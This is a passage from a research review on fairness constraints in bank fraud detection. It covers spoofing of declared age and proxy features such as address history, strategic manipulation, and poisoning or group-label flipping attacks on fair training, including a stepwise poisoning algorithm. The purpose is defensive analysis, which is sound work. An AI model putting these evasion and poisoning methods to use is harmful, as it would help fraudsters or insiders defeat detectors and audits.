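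But a bank owns its model, so it can measure the gain more directly. It can take its known frauds, score each one with a younger and an older age, apply the matching thresholds and compare the two miss rates. It is harder to decide what else to change. A fraudster who enters a false date of birth changes one field, while one who uses a stolen identity may also change the address and credit history. The strict definition of the spoofing gain holds the rest of the scheme fixed, so a bank that wants to predict what fraudsters will do should probably also test whole identities.

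The usual test on past applications will barely show the problem. In the BAF data, 37% of fraudulent applications use an older identity. With that mix, separate thresholds in Case B would raise the overall miss rate on past frauds from 44% to 45%, which a bank might accept for the sake of fairness. If every fraudster then claimed to be older, the miss rate would reach 60%. In Case A, the rate on past frauds stays at 36%. The loss of less than one percentage point that Cruz and colleagues measured for FairGBM also comes from a test on past applications, so the gain from spoofing could be large or zero.

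### Equal rates for groups, unequal treatment for a person

Legitimate applicants can also have a reason to lie. With separate thresholds in Case B, a legitimate younger applicant has a 5% risk of refusal, which falls to 1.2% if they claim to be older. A legitimate older applicant who claims to be younger would raise their risk from 5% to 15%. Although the groups have equal FPRs, most people would do better or worse under the other label because their own features would stay the same.

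Fairness researchers have studied this under the name envy-freeness. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) call a system with a separate classifier for each group envy-free if each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's classifier would be. Most members of each group then have no reason to misreport their group, if they want accurate decisions. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes the same idea as a majority choosing to keep the model assigned to their group when offered all the models.

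Ustun and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a patient has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. A fraudster gains from the errors that the condition is supposed to limit. When fraud is rare, missed fraud also has little effect on accuracy. If the miss rate among younger applicants rose from 36% to 60%, the group's overall error rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. The thresholds in Case B fail the envy-freeness test because honest younger applicants would be better off under the threshold for older applicants. But a bank could pass the test with another pair of models and still leave fraudsters a large reward for lying.

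*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which no individual wants to change groups before the algorithm decides. It proves that balancing error rates guarantees this in the decision problems it studies. The guarantee doesn't hold in Case B, where honest people of different ages look different to the model. Even if the bank balanced both kinds of error, an honest younger applicant could lower their risk of refusal by claiming to be older.

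Balancing both kinds of error, as equalized odds requires, would remove the fraudsters' gain in this example, but the bank would miss many more frauds. Case A already satisfies equalized odds with the two thresholds, since the detector misses 36% of frauds under either age. In Case B, the detector catches 64% of frauds with younger identities but only 40% of those with older ones, and it can't catch more frauds with older identities without exceeding the 5% FPR. The bank would have to make its decisions about younger applicants worse, by adding some randomness, until it caught only 40% of frauds with younger identities too. Fraudsters would then pass 60% of the time with either age, so they would have no reason to prefer one.

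The bank could instead equalise only the miss rates. In Case B the single threshold already does that, but honest older applicants still face three times the risk of refusal. Any gap between the thresholds that helps them will also help a fraudster who claims to be their age.

Equal miss rates remove the average gain here only because the fraudsters run the same schemes under both ages. That assumption may be close to true for stolen and invented identities, since the same fraudsters submit both sets of applications, but it is a bad one for people who have one true identity and lie about which group they belong to.

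### When the agents could misreport their group

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) tested that second situation in a simulation in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*. They trained classifiers with and without a fairness method on standard fairness datasets, which covered topics such as income, bar-exam results and creditworthiness. They then let each simulated person, or agent, report false features to get a better decision.

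The agents lie according to a simple calculation. Let x be an agent's true features, x′ the reported ones, and f the classifier's decision, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Lying has a cost c, which in this experiment is the straight-line distance between x and x′. The agent chooses the report that gives the highest value of

f(x′) − f(x) − c(x, x′)/B.

B is the manipulation budget. Acceptance is worth at most 1, so an agent never lies at a cost above B. An agent the classifier would accept anyway has no reason to lie. When B is zero, everyone tells the truth, and when it is very large, everyone can get accepted.

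Estornell and colleagues mostly study classifiers that don't use group membership to make decisions. For one set of tests, they used EqOdds, a group-aware method that adjusts a finished classifier's predictions, and let agents misreport their group like any other feature. They still measured fairness by the agents' true groups. Unfairness changed sharply at B = 1, the smallest budget that let agents misreport their group. Fairness reversals, in which the classifier trained to be fair ends up less fair than the ordinary one, were also more dramatic than in the group-blind tests.

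In these experiments, "positive" means acceptance, the opposite of its meaning in fraud detection. A false positive is therefore an unqualified person whom the classifier accepts, which corresponds to a fraud that the detector misses. The tests with EqOdds compared the groups on an averaged version of the false positive rate, so they measured something closer to equal miss rates than to a bank's predictive equality.

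Estornell and colleagues attribute the jump to the way EqOdds handles agents from different groups. The construction by Hardt and colleagues shows why a correction of this type would have this effect. Their method randomly replaces some of the answers of a yes-or-no classifier. For two groups, it needs four probabilities: the chance of a final "yes" after an original "yes" and after an original "no", in each group. The final decision depends only on the original answer, the declared group and chance.

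An agent who changes the declared group therefore exchanges one complete set of probabilities for the other. Agents can shift a continuous feature such as income by small amounts, so the effect on fairness grows gradually with the budget. Changing a group coded as 0 or 1 uses exactly 1 unit of the budget, so below that budget no agent can do it, and at that budget every agent who would benefit can. The probabilities were set to balance the error rates of people who reported their groups truthfully. Once many of them take the other group's probabilities, the error rates of the true groups are no longer balanced.

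In the bank's example, fraudsters gain more from lying about their age under random corrections than under separate thresholds. Suppose the bank has the flags from the 1.85 threshold but not the scores. To bring both FPRs to 5%, it can randomly cancel 53% of the flags on older applicants and flag 1.8% of the younger applicants who had passed. (Equalized odds would further adjust these probabilities to balance the miss rates.) In Case B, a fraudster would then pass 43% of the time as a younger applicant and 74% as an older one, a gain of 31 points, compared with 24 under separate thresholds.

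In Case A, separate thresholds had removed the reward for lying, but the random corrections create a new one. The miss rate is 43% with a younger identity and 64% with an older one. Random cancellations let through obvious frauds as often as borderline cases, whereas a higher threshold lets through only the borderline cases. If the system draws a new random number for each application, a fraudster can also resubmit a flagged scheme under another older identity. More than three quarters of the flagged schemes would pass within two draws. A bank that has the scores should use them instead of random corrections, even if both methods produce the same FPRs.

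The experiment shows that a group-aware correction can fail abruptly once people can lie about their group. It is weaker evidence about banks, because the simulated agents each have one true identity and know how the classifier will respond, and because the results measure fairness between true groups, not the amount of fraud that gets through. The critical budget of 1 comes from coding the groups as 0 and 1, so it doesn't measure how much money or effort a false identity takes in practice. Agents could also change other yes-or-no features at the same budget if those features were coded the same way, which may account for some of the jump.

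### Ordinary models have lenient groups too

A defender of fairness methods can reply that fraudsters can also exploit bias. If a detector treats one group more harshly than another, a fraudster can claim to belong to the group treated more leniently. Under the ordinary model in Case A, that claim is worth 22 points. The fairness method replaced this incentive to lie with a smaller one, so it would be odd to blame it for the incentive that remains.

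People do respond to such incentives. CBS News, in *Man Changes Gender On Government ID To Get Cheaper Car Insurance*, reported on an Alberta driver in his twenties with one accident on his record. An insurer quoted him $4,500 a year for a new car and, when he asked, said the price would be about $3,400 if he were a woman. He then changed the gender on his government identification to get the lower price. No fairness rule was involved. The insurer charged men and women different premiums, and Viney (2018) notes in *Christine Viney on CBC's Calgary Eyeopener* that courts have approved this practice. Because only the sex differed between the driver's two quotes, they also isolated its effect on the price, which is the kind of measurement a bank would want. A rule that made the insurer ignore sex would have removed the reward.

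The same argument arises in airport security, where *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* examines the objection that attackers can change their attributes and behaviour to avoid matching the profile that triggers inspection. Whatever its purpose, a system that relaxes its checks for people with a visible characteristic gives attackers a reason to acquire that characteristic.

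For a bank, the reply holds to the extent that the ordinary model penalises the declared age itself, which in the notation above means that k must be large compared with r. It fails in Case B, where the ordinary model didn't treat any declared age more leniently. Honest older people were refused more often there, but claiming to be 30 wouldn't have made a fraudster less likely to be flagged. Many ordinary detectors may be like the one in Case B, since using group membership in decisions can be legally difficult, as Estornell and colleagues point out. If a bank has kept age out of its model and then adds age-specific thresholds, declared age begins to affect its decisions.

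Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the two cases, and the BAF fraud rates give a rough idea of where. Fraud is twice as common among applications with an older age, so a model that uses age has a statistical reason to penalise it. By Bayes' rule, doubling the prior odds of fraud also doubles the odds given the rest of the application. In the illustration, one extra point of score multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a doubling is worth about 0.35 points. The remaining 0.26 of the 0.61 gap would then come from other differences between honest applicants.

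With this split, the ordinary model misses 44% of frauds with a younger identity and 31% with an older one. With separate thresholds, the figures are 36% and 46%. Claiming to be young used to raise a fraudster's chance of being missed by 13 percentage points, whereas now claiming to be old raises it by 10. This supports both the defender of fairness methods, who says an incentive to lie already existed, and the critic, who says the method created a new one.

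Which age group a lie favours matters to a bank if fraudsters already prefer older identities for their credit lines, as Jesus and colleagues suspect. Under the ordinary model in this mixed case, an older identity is less likely to pass, so it pays more on average only if its credit line is at least 43% larger. With separate thresholds, the older identity passes more often and also brings the larger credit line. Even in Case A, where the method removes the spoofing gain completely, any increase in the credit line is now enough to make an older identity worth the risk, whereas before the line had to be about twice as large.

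## Does hiding the attribute from the model solve the problem?

A bank can stop rewarding a false age by keeping age out of the detector. If the decision depends only on the other features, two applications that differ only in the declared group get the same score and face the same threshold, so the spoofing gain is zero. The bank must also remove any feature derived from the date of birth, such as the applicant's age when they first borrowed money, because a false date would change that too.

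Hiding age doesn't necessarily help honest applicants. In Case A of the made-up example, where the detector penalised an older declared age, removing age also removes the gap in false positive rates (FPRs). In Case B the detector never used age, so the bank would still refuse honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones. To equalise those rates without using age as an input, the bank has to train the model with a fairness method. The model can then favour older applicants only through features that tend to go with being older.

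### Features that stand in for the group

Researchers call such features proxies. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hiding gender was enough to make a card-fraud detector fair. The team, mostly from the fraud-detection company Featurespace, trained gradient-boosting models with and without the cardholder's gender on two simulated sets of card transactions, with 1,000 and 2,000 cardholders. They set each model's threshold so that it raised five false alarms for every fraud it caught.

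FPRs in card fraud are so low that a large relative gap between two of them can look small in percentage points. For example, 0.4% is only a tenth of a percentage point below 0.5%, but it is a fifth lower. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore divided each gap by the larger rate and treated anything above 5% as significant. On that measure, men and women had significantly different FPRs in both datasets, and dropping gender didn't reduce the bias. The share of fraud caught hardly differed between men and women at this decision threshold, but it did differ when the team allowed fewer false alarms.

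Kamalaruban and colleagues attribute the result to proxies for gender but don't identify the proxies. The models may also have made little use of gender, in which case removing it would change little. Both datasets are simulated, so any proxies in them come from the simulators. Still, the finding agrees with Pombal and colleagues' experiments on real account applications, where hiding the group label sometimes widened the gap in FPRs. Neither study tested spoofing. In card fraud, the recorded gender is the cardholder's, and the thief doesn't declare one.

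A fairness method can make proxies more valuable to a fraudster. Suppose that honest scores are as in Case B, that 80% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones have a long history at one address, and that within each age group this history is unrelated to the rest of the score. A group-blind model can reach an FPR of 5% in both groups if it flags people with a long address history when they score above 2.69 and everyone else when they score above 1.54. The gap between these thresholds is 1.15 points, almost double the 0.61 needed when thresholds are set by age. It has to be larger because a fifth of older applicants don't get the higher threshold and a fifth of younger applicants do.

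On the same frauds as before, the detector misses 32% of those without a long address history and 75% of those with one. The table compares this model with separate age thresholds. The last row assumes that stolen identities are as likely to have a long address history as honest people of the same age.

| What the fraudster changes | Gain against the group-blind fair model | Gain against separate age thresholds |
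|---|---|---|
| Only the date of birth, from younger to older | 0 | +24 points |
| Only the address history, from short to long | +43 points | 0 |
| The whole identity, from younger to older | +26 points | +24 points |

Someone who lies only about their date of birth gains nothing under the group-blind model. A thief who can choose between stolen identities does slightly better than under the explicit age rule, and better still if they pick victims with long address histories. In a real model, leniency would probably depend on many features, so faking one would help less. But a stolen identity can come with many of those features at once.

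The group-blind model also treats some honest older people badly. It refuses 18% of those without a long address history and 2% of those with one. The average for older applicants is 5%.

### How a fair model can become the less fair one

Honest applicants also change their data to get better decisions, often lawfully. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) gives the example of two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 stimulus payment. One puts all of it towards the debt, while the other saves half. The first gets a better credit score, although both are arguably about equally likely to repay a loan.

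Estornell and colleagues studied how such behaviour affects the fairness of group-blind models. When each simulated agent has a single feature and the model approves everyone who reaches a threshold, an agent below the threshold does best to report a value that just reaches it, if the manipulation budget allows, and otherwise to tell the truth.

The model therefore approves everyone whose true value is close enough to the bar. It would approve the same people if everyone told the truth and the bar were lower. As the budget grows, this effective bar falls until everyone passes and the groups' approval rates are equal.

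Suppose the true scores of an advantaged group have a mean of 1 and those of a disadvantaged group have a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary model approves people who score above 0.5, the most accurate threshold, and the fair model approves those who score above 1.5. The table gives each group's approval rates.

| | Ordinary model | Stricter fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tells the truth | 69% and 31% (gap of 38 points) | 31% and 7% (gap of 24 points) |
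| Everyone can add up to one point | 93% and 69% (gap of 24 points) | 69% and 31% (gap of 38 points) |

The fair model started with the smaller gap because it refused most people in both groups. Once agents can add a point, its effective bar drops to 0.5, where the ordinary model's began, and its gap grows to what the ordinary model's used to be. The ordinary model's effective bar drops to −0.5, where most people in both groups pass, so it now has the smaller gap, which is called a fairness reversal.

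Estornell and colleagues proved that the reversal doesn't depend on such convenient numbers. Their theorem covers gaps in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and assumes that bigger lies use up more of an applicant's budget. If the fair model's bar is higher than that of the most accurate model, there is some budget at which the fair model is at least as unfair as the ordinary one. Both models' effective bars fall as the budget grows, but the fair model's stays higher. The ordinary model's gap therefore disappears first, while the fair model's bar still has to fall through levels at which the groups' rates differ. The theorem doesn't establish how large the budget must be, or whether real applicants have that much.

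The result extends to models with many features, where a fair model is "more selective" if it approves only people the ordinary model would also approve, but not all of them. If the fair model is more selective, a reversal is guaranteed at some budget. Under further conditions, which Estornell and colleagues found roughly held in much of their data, a reversal happens only if the fair model is more selective.

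Whether a fair model turns out selective depends partly on how much weight it gives to fairness. Estornell and colleagues' fair model maximises

(1 − α) × accuracy − α × gap between the groups,

where α runs from 0 to 1. For approval rates, they prove that the fair model is more selective exactly when α is above zero and no higher than a limit set by the population. For some populations that limit is zero or negative, so the guarantee never applies. Otherwise, the risky models are those that aim for some fairness while keeping most of their accuracy, which is probably what many institutions would choose.

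The experiments illustrate both ways of closing a gap. Estornell and colleagues report these approval rates, before any manipulation, for models that use two features:

| Dataset and prediction | Group | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Men | 63% | 42% |
| | Women | 45% | 39% |
| Community Crime: the favourable crime label | White | 84% | 62% |
| | Non-white | 26% | 23% |
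| Law School: passing the bar exam | White | 64% | 62% |
| | Non-white | 35% | 51% |

On the Adult dataset, the gap fell from 18 points to 3, but women's approval rate fell too. The fair models for Adult and Community Crime narrowed the gap mainly by refusing more people in the advantaged group, and fairness reversals followed. The Law School model approved many more non-white students and refused few additional white students, and it remained fairer than the ordinary model over a wide range of budgets. Reversals were common but not universal in the team's other experiments.

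### The same strictness can help accuracy

It also takes more manipulation to make a stricter model approve too many people. In the example with bars at 0.5 and 1.5, the fair model's effective bar drops from 1.5 to 0.5 once agents can add a point, and 0.5 is the most accurate bar. The ordinary model, which was trained for accuracy, is now too lenient. It is less accurate than the fair model, but it is also fairer.

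Estornell and colleagues prove that this accuracy reversal happens at some budget whenever a single-feature fair model has the higher threshold. With many features, they prove it for costs that depend on how much better the false application looks, but not for costs based on the distance between the true and false features. The accuracy and fairness reversals may happen at different budgets.

These results don't transfer directly to bank-account fraud. Predictive equality compares FPRs, which are measured only on honest applicants. If only fraudsters change their applications, the miss rate changes, but the FPRs stay the same until the bank retrains the model or moves its thresholds. A fairness reversal would need many honest applicants to manipulate their data.

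A bank that keeps its overall FPR at 5% also can't become stricter with everyone. It passes more honest older applicants and refuses a similar number of additional honest younger ones, so the fair model isn't more selective in the theorem's sense. Neither reversal is guaranteed. In the address-history example, the fair model misses 32% of frauds without a long history, compared with 44% for the ordinary model, so it is more robust against fraudsters who can't get the favoured feature. It is less robust than the ordinary model against those who can, missing 75% of frauds with a long history.

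Other work also finds that an institution can harm some groups if it enforces fairness without allowing for how people respond. In an experiment in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), fair thresholds chosen this way led to fewer approvals of qualified people in three groups and more in the African American group. Keswani and Celis prove that even when a model has equal approval rates, a disadvantaged group can need more effort to change a decision if its members start further from the approval threshold or find each change harder. Similarly, even with equal FPRs across ages, honest older applicants could have to do more to avoid being flagged.

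This work is still far from use in a deployed fraud detector. In her review of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) writes that it has yet to find a concrete application where anyone can deploy these methods and compare them with alternatives. She also notes that most of the theory assumes people know the decision rule in full, which they seldom do. *Partial Fairness Awareness* links fairness reversal to public knowledge of the fairness constraint, so keeping the constraint secret is an obvious remedy, though not necessarily a good one.

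### Does fairness move people closer to the boundary?

A separate argument is that fairness makes a model easier to fool with small changes, whoever makes them. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* about group-blind models, which don't use the attribute as an input. They base it on the decision boundary, the line at which a model's answer changes. If an example is close to the boundary, a small change is enough to move it across.

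Tran and colleagues divide the errors a model makes under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of examples it gets wrong even without an attack, and the boundary error is the share it gets right until someone slightly alters the input. Their fairness criterion is accuracy parity, which requires the same overall error rate in every group.

The theorem concerns two equally common classes with bell-shaped scores. One class has a mean of μ₋ and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a higher mean, μ₊, and a wider spread, K. The model separates them with a single boundary. Equal error rates require

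fair boundary = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) / (K + 1).

With means of −1 and 1 and K = 2, the fair boundary is at −0.33, and the model misclassifies 25% of each class. The most accurate boundary is at 0.24, where the model misclassifies 11% of the narrow class and 35% of the wide one. Making the model fair therefore moves the boundary towards the middle of the narrow class, where examples are densest. About 29% more correctly classified examples then lie very close to the boundary, where a small attack can push them across. Training the model to resist attacks would move the boundary in the opposite direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the three boundaries stay in this order as long as K and the size of the attack aren't too large.

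But the theorem assumes that the protected groups are the classes the model predicts. In fraud detection, the two groups would be fraudsters and honest applicants, and fairness would mean misclassifying the same share of each. A bank with an FPR of 5% would have to miss 5% of fraud. Equalising the FPRs of older and younger honest applicants is a different requirement, and it could put more or fewer frauds near the threshold, depending on their scores.

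The experiments used images of faces, which the models sorted by ethnicity or age band, and two standard image collections of clothing and everyday objects. As Tran and colleagues gave fairness more weight, the average distance to the boundary fell. They estimated this distance from the difference between a model's two highest class probabilities. On the ethnicity task, the fair models had boundary errors up to 9% larger than the ordinary model's.

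An attack on an image makes tiny changes to many pixels. A fraudster usually changes a few fields, sometimes by a lot, and can't change others, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on application forms. Later reviews add little evidence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences for machine-learning models interact, lists evasion as easier against group-fair models and gives the same boundary argument. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes the point by citing Tran and colleagues.

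As a remedy, Tran and colleagues also propose capping the penalty for any one example during training. Common training objectives penalise a misclassified example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few extreme cases can shift the boundary towards them. With the cap, their fair models make fewer errors under attack.

### Training for fairness and robustness together

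Researchers have also tried to make fair models resistant to attacks. They usually use adversarial training, which searches for small changes to each training example that would raise the model's error, and then trains the model on the changed examples.

In *To Be Robust and To Be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) combined adversarial training with fairness methods that act before, during or after training. They tested the combinations on the Adult income data, the COMPAS reoffending data, German credit records and photographs of celebrities. Their main attacker aimed to make the model unfair by raising one group's scores and lowering the other's. On the photographs, a small attack widened the gap between young and old people's true positive rates from 0.03 to 0.86.

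Fairness training alone did not protect the models from this attack. Adversarial training for accuracy helped, and combining it with a fairness method helped more. On the Adult dataset, training a model against attacks on its fairness also made it more resistant to attacks on its accuracy. Chai and Wang's mathematical bounds connect the two kinds of robustness. This doesn't contradict Tran and colleagues, because a fairness constraint may weaken an ordinary model and robust training may still protect both its fairness and its accuracy. However, a fraudster only wants to pass and has no interest in widening the gap between groups.

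A later test on tabular data is closer to the bank's problem. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) predicted income on the Adult dataset without using sex as an input. Their attacks could alter six numerical fields, such as hours worked and years of education, but not categories such as occupation. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The table gives the results under their strongest attack, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

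| Model | Training | Correct decisions the attack reversed | Gap in positive predictions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 14.3% | 23.9 points | 64.1% |
| | Adversarial | 2.4% | 19.2 points | 71.9% |
| | Adversarial and fair | 1.9% | 9.2 points | 67.3% |
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 18.6% | 24.2 points | 62.8% |
| | Adversarial | 3.3% | 18.9 points | 74.2% |
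| | Adversarial and fair | 3.0% | 9.6 points | 71.1% |

The attack reversed slightly fewer decisions after Rivas and Frank added the fairness limit, which suggests that fairness does not always make models easier to fool. With only three runs, though, the difference for the neural network could be chance. The limit halved the gap between men and women and lowered balanced accuracy by three to five points, but both models remained more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones.

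Under attack, the adversarially trained neural network recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by about 10 points. Adding the fairness limit reversed the gap, to about 10 points in women's favour. This could happen because Rivas and Frank constrained overall prediction rates but not true positive rates. They also didn't test a model with the fairness limit but no adversarial training, so their results don't show whether the limit weakens an otherwise ordinary model, which is the kind many banks would have.

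Another approach is to predict how people will respond and train for that. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, look for the model with the lowest error in its worst-off group after everyone has manipulated their features. Groups may have different manipulation budgets. On four datasets, their group-blind models generally did better on this measure than fair models that ignored manipulation. Raising the model's threshold by the average budget worked about as well when all groups had the same budget, but did worse than their models as the budgets diverged. The method requires the institution to know each group's manipulation costs, and it assumes that nobody can change their group. That assumption is reasonable for an honest applicant with one identity, but a thief with a list of stolen identities can choose a victim from whichever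 group has the most favourable features.

### What a fraudster can still change

Estimates of an attacker's chances depend heavily on which fields the attacker can alter. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked models of card fraud and loan default while requiring the altered records to remain possible. On a set of loan records, they first let the attack change anything and then discarded impossible results, such as instalments that didn't match the size of the loan, which left fewer than four successful attacks on average. When they built the rules and the limits on the attacker into the search, they found about 2,800. But on a set of online transactions, restricting the fields an attacker could change stopped most of the attacks that otherwise worked.

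Zeng and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence what they report about themselves but can't change credit-bureau records. Under that assumption, a group-blind bank's exposure depends on which proxy for age its model uses. If the model favours older applicants through something they type into the form, anyone can copy it, but editing the form gains nothing if the model relies on a long credit history that the bank checks with a bureau. Someone inventing a person would have to build up that history first. But a thief who applies as a real 63-year-old gets the victim's credit history without altering any record.

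Adversarial training was the strongest defence in Zeng and colleagues' tests, but it prepares a model for small changes to a record. Replacing one person's entire record with another's is a much larger change, and every field in the new record may be genuine. None of the defences they compared was a fairness method, so the tests don't show how well a fairness-constrained fraud detector would resist attack.

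Hiding age from the model at the decision also doesn't correct false ages in the training data. A method such as FairGBM still learns from the ages that past applicants declared, so false ones can change how the detector treats people even when it makes decisions without receiving their ages.

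## What can false group labels do to training, and can training resist them?

FairGBM and similar methods compare the groups' error rates in the training records. In a small group, a few records can change the error rate a lot. An attacker can therefore put false records into a small group and distort the fairness comparison far more than the overall error that an ordinary model minimises.

### How far 1,000 false records can move an average

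Among 100,000 applications with the same proportions as the base BAF data, about 23,000 give an age over 50, and 414 of those are fraudulent. If an attacker controls 1% of the data and files all 1,000 records as frauds by over-50s, the false records outnumber that group's real frauds by more than two to one.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, calculate how far such an attacker can move a rate. Let α be the share of the data that the attacker controls, and let r be the share of the genuine data that the rate averages over. The rate can then move by at most

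α / [(1 − α)r + α].

They prove this for flag rates and for the share of positive cases a model recognises, which in fraud detection is the share of frauds it catches. The same argument works for the FPR. With α at 1%, the limits for the BAF-like data are:

| Rate | Genuine records behind it | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud caught, over-50s | 414 | 71 points |
| Share of fraud caught, younger applicants | 693 | 59 points |
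| FPR, over-50s | 22,586 | 4.3 points |
| FPR, younger applicants | 76,307 | 1.3 points |

Predictive equality is much harder to distort than equal opportunity because it averages over the many honest applicants. But a shift of 4.3 points is still large for a bank aiming for an FPR of 5%.

The made-up scores from Case B, where the model ignores declared age, show how such a shift could affect a bank with a separate threshold for each age group. Adding 1,000 false records that give an older age, have very high risk scores and carry the label "honest" raises the older group's recorded FPR from 5% to 9%. To get it back to 5%, the bank has to raise that group's threshold from 2.26 to 3.02, and the detector then misses 85% of frauds that declare an older age, up from 60%.

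The same records would do much less damage to a bank with a single threshold and an overall FPR cap of 5%. Its threshold would rise from 1.85 to 1.95, and its miss rate from 44% to 48%. The attacker also needs records that look suspicious, because a thousand false records with low scores would only lower the older group's recorded FPR from 5% to 4.8%.

This example is close to a worst case, because a bank refuses high-scoring applications and so never labels them honest. To get such records into the training data, the attacker would have to use an insider, add them before the bank adopted the detector, or work gradually through routine retraining with applications that score just under the current threshold.

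### Attacks on fair training

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether a fairness constraint makes poisoning more harmful. They trained logistic regression models on the COMPAS reoffending data and the Adult income data, with and without an equalized-odds constraint. The attacker added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones.

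In the weaker version of the attack, every added record was genuine and correctly labelled, and the attacker only chose which ones to add. In the stronger version, the attacker could also reverse a record's outcome. Neither version changed group labels on their own. The most effective algorithm worked like this:

1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. For each candidate record, measure the model's error on it, and the gap between the groups' error rates if all the poison consisted of copies of that record.
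3. Add the record with the highest weighted sum of the two.
4. Update the model and return to step 2 until the poison is complete.

The table shows accuracy on clean test data under whichever of the team's algorithms did the most damage. The "gap" is the largest difference between the groups' error rates that the constraint allowed in training.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Chosen records | Chosen records, outcomes reversible |
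|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| | Fair, gap up to 0.10 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| | Fair, gap up to 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| | Fair, no gap | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| Adult | Ordinary | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| | Fair, gap up to 0.10 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 85.5% |
| | Fair, gap up to 0.01 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| | Fair, no gap | 92.7% | 89.3% | 81.1% |

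The fair models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones in every comparison, and on COMPAS they also became less fair. With chosen records alone, the model trained to a gap of 0.01 had a gap of 0.37 on COMPAS test data, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary model under attack and 0.21 for the ordinary model with no attack. This fairness reversal starts in the training data. The results for Adult were milder and less consistent.

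This happens because a small group's error rates are easy to change with poisoned records. In COMPAS, the smallest combination of race and outcome was black defendants with the less common outcome, who made up 7% of about 2,100 clean records, or roughly 150 people. The attacker could add about 210 records, and the most effective attack algorithm put most of them in this group. The ordinary model misclassified almost all of the poisoned records, which means it treated them as noise. The fair model with a gap of 0.01 had to match error rates that now depended on the poisoned records, and it did so mainly by classifying white defendants less accurately.

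Random changes to the data did far less harm than a deliberate attack. When Chang and colleagues added randomly chosen records to COMPAS, or reversed outcomes at random, the same fair model kept an accuracy of about 90%. Honest applicants who occasionally make mistakes on a form are therefore unlikely to do as much harm as an attacker.

A bank would probably not see losses of the same size. Chang and colleagues first removed the examples that were hardest to classify, 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult, and gave them to the attacker. A logistic regression model is right only about 67% of the time on the full COMPAS data, so the fair models started from an unusually high accuracy, and the poisoned examples were unusually hard to classify. The attacker also knew the clean data and the fairness constraint. Equalized odds depends partly on the rarest outcome in the smallest group, but a fraud detector's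 constraint would leave that outcome out if it used predictive equality instead.

### Changing only the recorded group

An attacker can edit existing records instead of adding fake ones. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) derives the smallest change to a dataset that makes a fair training method produce a classifier of the attacker's choice. The attacker can alter outcomes and group labels but no other features, and the classifiers are group-blind.

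Suppose the attacker wants the bank to use the ordinary, unfair model. That model doesn't use group labels, so changing them affects how fair it looks but not how accurate it is. If the attacker changes enough labels to make the model look perfectly fair, the fair training method will select it, because it is the most accurate model available and now appears to meet the fairness requirement.

Jo and colleagues use equal opportunity, and prove that the smallest share of records the attacker must change is

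fairness gap × smaller group's share / max(catch rate, miss rate).

Here the fairness gap is the larger of the two differences between a group's catch rate and the overall catch rate. The smaller group's share is the number of positive cases in the group with fewer of them, divided by the total number of records. An attacker can achieve this minimum by changing group labels alone, so an attacker with this aim gains nothing by also altering outcomes.

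The formula also covers predictive equality if honest applicants replace frauds in it. In Case B, the ordinary detector flags 10.7% of honest over-50s and 3.2% of honest younger people. An attacker could hide that whole gap by altering about 1,400 of the 100,000 records so that flagged, honest over-50s are listed as younger. Both groups would then appear to have an FPR of 4.9%, but the detector would still refuse 10.7% of honest applicants who are actually over 50.

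The attack again needs fewer false labels when the outcome is rare. Suppose a group-blind detector catches 78% of frauds recorded with an older age and 56% of those recorded with a younger one. Changing the age on about 90 records, fewer than one in a thousand, would make the two catch rates look equal.

For any other target, Jo and colleagues use a two-stage attack. The attacker first reverses outcome labels until the chosen classifier is the most accurate one, then changes group labels until it also looks fair. Here they can only give a range for the size of the smallest attack.

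Jo and colleagues also tested the attack on a synthetic dataset. They changed the group label in 3.2% of the records, and three fair training methods then produced significantly unfair models. Two of the three were designed to withstand corrupted data, and one of those also had a clean validation set. The attack did about as much damage as the alternatives they compared, or more, including Chang and colleagues' attack using chosen records.

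A fraudster who only submits applications can't carry out this attack, because it requires changing other people's records and choosing which ones to change based on the model's decisions. An employee or a data supplier could more realistically do it. A fairness audit is only as reliable as its group labels, since an audit of the altered records would find nothing wrong.

### Poisoning that needs no fairness constraint

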